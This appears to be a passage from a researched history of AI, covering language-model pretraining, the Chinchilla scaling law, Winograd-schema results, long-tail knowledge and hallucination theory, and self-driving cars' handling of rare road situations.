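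The results are mixed on the first of the three tests, whether each new area needs fewer additions. Within a task, each further gain of the same size needs ten times as much data as the last, and an n-gram model of English is no use for French. But the same 300 million images helped with four different tasks. Cyc's builders had hoped for this kind of reuse, and the images provided it without anyone deciding which facts were general.

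The second test concerns cases unlike those in training, and the evidence is thinner. More data made Banko and Brill's programs more accurate on a newspaper left out of training, though it was also edited English prose. Flu Trends failed when people's searches changed. Sun and colleagues tested new tasks, but mostly on ordinary photographs. They noted that many of their categories had few images and that training seemed to work anyway. Overall scores can't confirm this for the rare categories, because a network can fail on most of them with little effect on its average.

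## 2018 to 2026: pretraining on most of the available text

From 2018, researchers reused what networks had learned from text, as they had done with 300 million photographs, but on a far larger scale. They first trained a network to predict text in general, a stage called pretraining, and then adapted it to particular jobs. The largest language models grew from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. Relying on pretraining to cure brittleness means betting that the training text touches on nearly everything people write about, so that few cases in use will be unlike all of it.

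### What a model learns by predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats these steps over billions of them:

1. The model turns each token in a passage into a list of numbers, much like a word vector.
2. It combines the lists, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings".
3. From the result it calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
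4. The training program looks up which token the author actually wrote, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

Some tokens are hard to predict without knowledge that nobody gives the model explicitly, such as how to add or that ice melts. The last number in a worked sum is one example, and the English half of a bilingual page is another. Reducing the error on these tokens pushes the parameters towards any calculation that predicts them correctly. The result is sometimes a skill the model can use elsewhere and sometimes a shortcut that works only on passages of that form.

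An n-gram model counts each sequence separately, so it can be trained on "the vet weighed the hamster" a thousand times and learn nothing about "the vet weighed the ferret". A neural network uses the same parameters for all sequences. The words "hamster" and "ferret" appear in similar sentences, so training gives them similar numerical representations, and most of what the model learns about one, including mistakes, carries over to the other.

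In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) told OpenAI's GPT-3 that a "Gigamuru", a made-up word, was a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that was a gift from an uncle and was fun to play at home. Stupid Backoff would have ignored the word because it would have found no sequence containing it.

### The bet on scale

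The best-known argument for the bet is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), published the year before GPT-3. Sutton argued that building human knowledge into programs helps at first, then stops helping and even gets in the way, while general methods that can use ever more computing power win in the end. His argument implies that Cyc was bound to lose to such methods. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

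But pretraining on human writing only partly fits Sutton's essay. He wanted programs that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a large body of text mostly records what people have discovered. He also focuses on computing power and says little about where the data should come from.

The GPT-3 paper tested the bet. Until then, adapting a pretrained model to a new task usually took thousands of labelled examples and further training. Brown and colleagues guessed that a large enough model could pick up a task from an instruction and a few examples given before the question, with no change to its parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat the overall score of BERT-Large, an earlier model trained on 125,000 examples. This was much better evidence than Cyc ever produced that a system can need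 few additions to handle a new area.

But the results were uneven. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, on judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and rephrasing the task several ways did not help. It set a record on a benchmark of everyday physics but had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

### What ten times as much text buys

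Developers could place such large bets because the average error falls predictably. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average error per token. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the author wrote.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
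- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
- A and α determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

People call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly with the published constants. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and the paper had rounded β too coarsely. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. B is very uncertain, with a standard error of about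 1,293.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla. The first two terms come to about 1.899 however much text there is. Adding the third gives:

| Training text | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 2.096 | |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.984 | about 0.11 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 1.935 | about 0.05 |

The first tenfold increase adds 900 billion tokens and the second adds 9 trillion, yet the second yields less than half as much improvement. Returns diminish faster here than they did with photographs, where gains were logarithmic and each tenfold increase yielded the same improvement. The geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens rises from about 12 percent to 14.

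The last two rows are extrapolations, because the original runs used at most 500 billion tokens. A better formula may also exist. On one collection of training runs, a revised law in *Skaling* (2026) had less than half the error of the Chinchilla formula when extrapolating to more data.

None of this reveals much about any particular rare case. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing an obscure kind of fact, and the probability the model gives the right token rises from under 1 percent (a loss of 5) to 37 percent (a loss of 1). That is a huge improvement for anyone who asks about such facts, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.000004. The model could also get worse on these tokens while the average improved, and the curve would look the same. Models also tend to learn a fact later if it appears less often.

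### The police and the demonstrators

In 1995 Lenat used a pair of sentences to explain why people had to write common sense down by hand. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve such questions, but that a program that already had a few facts about police and demonstrators could answer them easily.

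*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of a test made of such pairs. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis has a similar pair about city councilmen. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 to test whether programs understand language. The two sentences in a pair had to differ by only a word or two, and simple word associations were not supposed to give the answer away. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50 percent, while people score about 95.

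At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs got 58 percent of 60 related questions right, a score that guessing could easily produce. Most of the others used hand-coded knowledge, and their builders had supplied only the facts that the published examples needed. These programs did no better than chance on new examples, so the added facts had fixed only the known failures.

Scores on the original collection of Winograd schemas then rose quickly. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1 percent in 2018. In May 2019, a system built on a pretrained model reached 72.5 percent, and by November another had reached 90.1 percent. Both had extra training on similar sentences, but GPT-3 scored between 88 and 90 percent in 2020 without it.

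Lenat's prediction failed, at least if "statistics" includes what a network learns from text, though it holds up better for the word counts of 1995. Lenat may also have been right that the task requires knowledge of police and demonstrators, because the network could have learned this in pretraining.

Another possibility is that the models had seen the answers. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, in a different format. But GPT-3 did only 2.6 percent worse on the questions with no detected overlap. If it had relied on memory alone, it should have scored around 50 percent on them. About 14 percent of the collection was also easier than intended, because those questions can be solved by simple associations, such as the fact that people repair roofs more often than fallen trees.

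Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the test's designers, no longer accept a high score as evidence of common sense. Their objection predates the high scores, although it could look like a change of standards after losing. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the group that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding.

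### WinoGrande and its paraphrases

WinoGrande, a 2019 test of about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, was built with an algorithm to reduce clues that a program could exploit. People score 94 percent. GPT-3 scored 70.2 percent with no examples in the prompt and 77.7 percent with a few, and GPT-4 later scored 87.5 percent.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded the questions that researchers usually report results on so that the blank came at the end. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the reworded questions. The best model, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78 to 70 percent, and from 88 to 66 percent on a sample of the original Winograd sentences.

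Leaked questions explain little of the drop on WinoGrande. The Pythia models' training text contained no exact copies of the questions, yet the 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 63 percent on the original wording and 52 percent on the paraphrases. The smallest Pythia scored 54 and 53. Making the model 12 times larger thus raised its score on the original wording by nine points but did not raise its score on the paraphrases, which suggests that it was learning something about how the questions were written. However, a search for exact copies misses near-duplicates, a problem that *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines.

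The drop may overstate the problem because the rewording also changed the scoring. For the original questions, Gevers and colleagues put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words that followed. In the paraphrases, nothing follows the option, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

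### Grape juice, frogs and an eclipse

In August 2020, Davis and Marcus tested GPT-3 on about 80 short scenarios they had written. In one, a very thirsty person with a cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They ran most scenarios at two settings, and GPT-3 succeeded in 45 percent of the 157 trials.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *My Bet* (2022) that this kind of criticism follows a cycle. A critic lists trivial tasks that a model fails and concludes that they need real intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and critics find slightly less trivial ones. Alexander retried six of the failures on a newer GPT-3, which got four right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted the argument as true but incomplete.

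Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They reran all 80 questions and found 50 percent successes, 40 percent failures and 10 percent flawed answers. The older model had correctly counted the frogs on a log after two of the six left and three more joined, but the newer one answered five. The answers had become less bizarre, but the five-point gain amounts to four answers.

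Another question was what an astronaut on the Moon would see if she looked towards Earth during a solar eclipse on Earth. GPT-3 described a black disk where the sun should be. That is roughly what someone on Earth would see, and nearly everyone who has written about a solar eclipse has described it from there.

In 2023, the LessWrong post *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 questions its author tried, a subset of those in Alexander's post. Readers suspected that the questions had leaked into the training data. One reader replied that the only answers in the blog posts were GPT-3's bad ones, so it was unclear how training on them would help. Another reworded a couple of the questions, and GPT-4 did just as well. This is weak evidence of real improvement because there were so few questions.

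Alexander's cycle is consistent with both outcomes at issue in this history. The models are getting less brittle if each new list of failures is harder for people too, but the failures have only moved if critics can always find questions that are trivial for people. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a fair test: if some kinds of problem stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that the models keep failing year after year.

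### Running short of text

Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 trillion. Using 100 times the computing power well requires making both the model and the training text about ten times larger, but the amount of text people write doesn't grow tenfold to match.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that if trends continued, training sets would become about as large as the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain, which means using more text than is optimal for a model's size under the scaling law. They may do so because small models are cheaper to run. By this forecast, the limit could already be close in 2026, but outsiders can't easily check because many developers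 don't disclose their training data.

In the worked example, the shortage of text accounts for only about 0.04 of the loss at 10 trillion tokens, so even an infinite supply of similar text would barely reduce the average loss. More text could still help with rare cases. Something that appears three times in 10 trillion tokens would appear about 30 times in 100 trillion, which could decide whether the model learns it.

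Villalobos and colleagues suggest three ways to keep improving models: synthetic data, transfer from subjects where data is plentiful, and methods that learn more from each token. Synthetic data is text that a program writes for training. A model can rewrite a web page as questions and answers, which gives the next model several versions of a fact that the web states once. But rewriting adds no new facts, and a model will repeat its mistakes in the text it writes. Banko and Brill had the same problem with programs that labelled their own training text.

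The risk is much smaller where a program can check the result. Developers can have a model write a million arithmetic problems or short computer programs, test the answers, and throw away the wrong ones. The same kind of checking lets developers train models on scored tasks. No such checker exists for most common-sense judgments, such as what a guest will think if the host goes to bed during dinner.

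Curating data means choosing or filtering text for quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is better, so curation can make a limited supply of text go further. It can also reduce coverage. A filter that favours well-edited prose may discard the only forum post about an unusual fault in an old boiler, much as Google's n-gram release left out rare sequences.

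### Data, scale or algorithms

People who agree that language models improved enormously disagree about why. If the main cause was more data, developers should respond to the remaining failures by collecting more, but if it was larger models or better algorithms, more text of the same kind may do little.

The scaling law gives the data view some support. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model with 280 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens takes about as much compute to train as one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.992 for the first and 1.974 for the second, so at that level of compute, adding text was better than adding parameters.

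GPT-3's results support the scale view. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions on the same mix of text. On a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller versions all scored close to chance, and only the full-sized model did noticeably better. The smaller versions were also much worse at arithmetic. In both cases, they could not use material that was in their training text.

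Each experiment varied model size or data within one basic design, so neither isolates the effect of algorithms. Design clearly matters too, because an n-gram model can't use words beyond its fixed limit, however much text it is trained on.

One of GPT-4's failures may have had a similar cause. It could make mistakes when asked for the third letter of the third word in a sentence, and Marcus took this as a sign that it did not understand "third" even after billions of training examples. But a reader of the *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs* post found that GPT-4 could give the third digit of the third three-digit prime number. Other readers blamed tokenization, because a model that receives "letter" as a single unit does not directly receive its individual letters. If they were right, the natural fix was to change how the model takes in text. Another reader doubted that tokenization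 could explain errors in counting whole words, and thought that sentences asking for a word by its position might be too rare in the training text.

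## Why rare cases are learned last: the long tail derived and measured

One suggested reason for GPT-4's trouble with word positions was that requests about them hardly ever occur in the training text. In many subjects, such as words, diseases and road events, a few kinds of case are common and very many are rare. As a collection of examples from such a subject grows, the share of cases it misses shrinks at a calculable rate, which can be very slow.

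### How much is still unseen after n samples

Suppose Zipf's law holds, so the item of rank k occurs with probability pₖ = C/k^s. C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and s is greater than 1. The closer s is to 1, the more of the total lies in the tail. After n independent samples, the chance that the next one is something new works out like this:

1. The chance that item k never came up is (1 − pₖ)^n, which is close to e^(−n × pₖ) when pₖ is small.
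2. If n × pₖ is well above 1, the item has almost certainly come up. If it is well below 1, it almost certainly has not.
3. The border lies near the rank K at which n × C/K^s = 1, so K = (Cn)^(1/s).
4. The unseen share is roughly the total probability of the items beyond K, which adds up to about C/(s−1) × K^(−(s−1)).
5. Since K grows as n^(1/s), the unseen share shrinks as n^(−(s−1)/s).

Halving the share therefore takes 2^(s/(s−1)) times as much data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives the same exponent along with the constant in front of it, which gives these figures:

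| s | Unseen after a million samples | Unseen after a billion samples | Data needed to halve the unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.003% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 34% | 18% | about 2,000 times as much |

For words in ordinary text, s is close to 1. Hutter found that in the first 20,469 words of one English book, more than half of the different words appeared only once. When s is exactly 1, the formula works only for a finite list, because the probabilities on an endless list would add up to infinity.

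By contrast, with a short list of 1,000 equally common items, the unseen share after 10,000 samples is about e^(−10), or 0.005 percent. Halevy and colleagues had this kind of "closed set" in mind, and the Cyc team's forecast of 0.1 new entries per article also required something like it. If entries followed a Zipf distribution, reducing the rate from two dozen per article to 0.1 would take 240², or about 58,000, times as many articles, even at s = 2.

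### Estimating the unseen share from things seen once

Nobody knows s for common sense, and small errors in it change the answer enormously. The Good–Turing estimate, which gave the 65 percent figure for ConceptNet, doesn't need s. If we remove a random sample from the collection, its item will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The share of samples that are one-offs therefore estimates the chance that a fresh sample will be new.

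With enough data, luck hardly affects the unseen share. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives bounds that hold for any distribution, Zipf or not. For a million independent samples, the chance that the unseen share is more than one percentage point above its average is at most e^(−100).

Web pages are not independent samples, though. If ten sites copy one obituary, a fact that one person wrote down once no longer counts as a single occurrence, so the estimate comes out too low. A developer also can't use the estimate to find out what is missing, only how much.

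### From unseen items to learning curves

Hutter used the unseen share to explain learning curves, which show how error falls as data grows. The learner in his model stores every item with its label, repeats the label if the item comes back, and fails on anything new, so its error equals the unseen share. The model assumes correct labels, independent samples and no ability to generalise, and Hutter calls it "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model".

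Hutter's mechanism does offer a reason for slow progress. The error of a model with a fixed, limited number of parameters typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), and large networks improve more slowly. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the exponent for training text is about 0.37, which would correspond to an s of about 1.6 if Hutter's mechanism were the whole cause.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced stored items with skills. They assume that what a model has to learn divides into separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which skills are needed in text follow Zipf's law. Finally, they assume that a model needs a threshold number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. If τ is 100 and one passage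 in ten million requires a skill, the model needs about a billion passages to learn it. The exponent is the same as Hutter's, because the threshold only rescales the amount of data.

They tested this on 500 small artificial tasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with s = 1.4. In each, a network had to work out whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. Networks learned each task rather suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency. The average error still fell smoothly, so a smooth error curve can be made up of hundreds of abrupt changes.

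The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On most tokens, models improved at several sizes rather than all at once. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to most tokens needing several skills, but the same pattern would appear if skills were not separate pieces at all. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponent from a more general model in which networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The exact exponents are therefore doubtful, but all these theories predict that common things are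 learned first, which researchers can test directly.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

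The document count is rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, only 33 percent contained enough to answer the question, so a count of ten may mean about three documents that state the answer. People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things are not inherently harder.

To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document, and trained a smaller model from scratch on what remained. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that used to have many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, since the original model already got most of them wrong. The drop is good evidence that the documents cause the correct answers.

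They doubted that more text would solve the problem. Enlarging a dataset by a moderate factor, such as five, usually brings small gains, and drawing on different sources may not help much either. They ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

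Larger models did better on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives 10^15 as a size that would be competitive. The larger figure is about six million times the size of the biggest BLOOM model, which is too far to extend the trend for a reliable forecast.

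### Rare objects in photographs

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did much the same for image models. They took 4,029 concepts from standard tests, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", and counted the training images that showed each concept and had a caption mentioning it. They then tested 34 models. For CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, accuracy on a concept rose by about the same amount each time its count grew tenfold. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data.

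Models might do better on common concepts only because the training set is more likely to include near-copies of the test pictures for those concepts. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a set of 200 million and used a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower, but it still depended on concept frequency in the same way.

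They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Some of this gap may come from difficulty rather than rarity, since a wormsnake is easy to confuse with other small snakes. Among the larger models, scores on the rare concepts rose by about 1.6 points for each extra point on ImageNet, so the gap was smaller for models that did better on ImageNet.

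### A floor under errors on arbitrary facts

If a fact has no connection to any other, such as a stranger's birthday, a model that never saw it can only guess or decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a theorem. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is how often the model gives a false answer. "I don't know" does not count as false.
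- N is the number of training examples.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. This is a Good–Turing estimate.
- m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model gives answers that it rates as more likely than 1/m and how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

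The theorem assumes that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others, so the rest of the data doesn't help predict it. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that people ask the same mix of questions as appears in the data. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the second and third terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model is wrong at least 18 percent of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 points, and the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate.

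A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The floor does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated: it never gives an answer, though the training data usually do. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports both parts of the theory with simulations. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the errors.

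Later training can teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. The graders in the Persian Gulf trial did the same in 1998. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90 percent confident, and giving one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each looked like a correct answer, as MYCIN's advice on cholera had.

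### Rare facts in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have stored much more of the tail than the trend in BLOOM's results suggested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. The models then answered questions about each fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first.

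For Gemini 3 Pro, popularity made little difference to storage and a large difference to recall:

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from reasoning first | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

On these facts, the model mostly has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. Cyc had a similar problem when its inference engine missed an answer that followed from its own assertions. In such cases, a better way of searching the stored knowledge may help more than adding text.

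Even a little-read Wikipedia page is prominent compared with most of what people write. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. The questions cover facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of the 32 models tested failed completely on only 2 to 3 percent of questions, but even the top scorer gave both versions on just 52 percent. Models gave both versions more often when more pages supported the less common one. Each answer had to appear in an authoritative source such as Wikipedia, so the test doesn't cover facts found only on obscure pages.

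Rare facts are hard to test because few sources cover them. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and other web pages. These sources confirmed 68.4 percent of the sampled claims and contradicted about 1 percent. They could not settle the other 30.5 percent, which might be rare knowledge or inventions. Leading models score above 90 percent on MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark, but it tests only what its question writers thought to ask.

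### New combinations of familiar parts

The Zipf derivation assumes that items are unrelated, which is true of birthdays but not of most rare situations. A thousand familiar objects can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these groups are rare, and a learner would never finish memorising them one by one. If it understood the objects and how they combine, it might need to see very few of the groups.

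*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on photographs containing objects that the models had seen in training but never together. When searching for a photograph to match a caption, the models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. Their success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' individual frequencies. If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the models handle the pair like something that appears in 10,000, so the rarer object still lowers performance.

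The result covers only objects appearing in the same picture. A program can find a photograph of a dog and a ladder by looking for each separately, which doesn't require understanding what happens when the dog climbs the ladder. Wiedemer and colleagues expect that harder combinations, such as matching several objects to their colours, may be less predictable.

Other rare cases follow from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. It is an arbitrary fact that *The Shining* came out in 1977, because no rule determines the year. An example of a systematic fact is that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which anyone who can compare decimals can work out without having seen this pair before.

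The limit on learning from samples applies fully to arbitrary facts. They have to appear often enough in the training data, or the model has to look them up or answer "I don't know." For systematic facts, the obstacle may be the method rather than the data. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 didn't need more examples of letter counting to get the right answer.

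A model that has learned the common answer instead of the rule can still fail on a case that follows from the rule. Anyone who knows how the Sun, Moon and Earth line up can work out what an astronaut on the Moon sees during a solar eclipse, but GPT-3 described the view from Earth instead. Hutter points out that the model of a learner that memorises would nearly apply to one that generalises if situations could be sorted into fixed groups, with each group treated as one item. But the groups probably change as the learner gets more data. The length of the tail therefore depends partly on the learner. For example, two patients who need fluids for different reasons are two items to a program with a rule for each disease, but one item to a program that can reason about dehydration.

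Many practical cases mix the two kinds. A doctor can reason from general principles that a patient who is losing fluid needs it replaced, but has to learn or look up which antibiotic kills a particular organism. Scientific guesses are also a mixture, because existing data make some of them likely without settling whether they are true. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. Such one-off facts raise the minimum error rate on birthdays, but they helped here because chemistry and genetics have patterns that extend to unrecorded cases.

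## Self-driving cars: collecting rare road situations, 2009 to 2026

Drivers constantly meet familiar things in new combinations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light next to a burst water main. Developers of driverless cars have long called such rare situations their main obstacle, and they have usually responded by collecting more driving data. Test cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015, with trained operators ready to take the wheel. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

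A language model can reply "I don't know", but a car's closest equivalent is to stop, which may block a road or cause a crash if it stops in the wrong place.

### The fleet data loop

Take a bicycle on a rack at the back of a car. Software that has seen few of these may report a cyclist riding dangerously close to the bumper, and brake. Developers deal with such errors in a loop:

1. A car records the event because something marked it as surprising, such as hard braking or a person taking over.
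2. Engineers search the fleet's logs for similar scenes, or program the cars to save any they meet from then on.
3. People label the scenes, here by marking the car and bicycle as one object. Software can do some of this, since it can use the later frames of a recording to work out what was in the earlier ones.
4. Engineers simulate variants, with the rack at another angle or the car braking at dusk.
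5. They retrain the model, check that it hasn't got worse on older scenes, and release it gradually.

A bigger fleet encounters rare events sooner. Suppose an event happens once every 100 million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would see it about once every 10,000 years. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would encounter it about once a year, and a million customers' cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would encounter it about 100 times a year.

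The loop has two weak points. If the software misreads a temporary sign and no incident follows, the recording looks like ordinary driving and step 1 never happens. Simulation can generate thousands of examples from one bicycle rack, but only after someone has thought to include bicycle racks.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Rare events also make it slow to prove that a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how slow. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that a car's rate is no higher than F, that chance has to be 5 percent or less, so

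n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this gives 275 million miles without a single death. Other questions need many more miles:

| Miles needed to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
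| That the rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row is also based on an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the car were only 5 percent better than people at avoiding deaths, its figure would rise to 215 billion miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Kalra pointed out in a separate commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, so widespread use would be the real test. Those 10,000 cars would still need about five years to drive the 11 billion miles. The developer would change the software many times in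 those years, and miles driven by an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the changes did not make the car less safe.

### Tesla's customers and Waymo's maps

Tesla and Waymo took different approaches to rare situations. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras. Customers who use its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software have to watch the road, and each time a driver takes over, Tesla gets a possible example of a software mistake. Its cars drive on nearly every kind of road and in nearly every kind of weather, and they don't rely on expensive sensors or detailed maps. If the software became good enough, Tesla could quickly offer driverless rides in many places.

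Waymo has far fewer cars, around 3,000 in late 2025, but they carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. An unfamiliar object usually still reflects the laser, so the car can avoid it without recognising it. This removes a class of failures involving objects lying in the road, much as a working model of dehydration would have done for MYCIN. A network can also learn to estimate distance from camera images, but then it depends on its training both to judge the distance and to identify the object.

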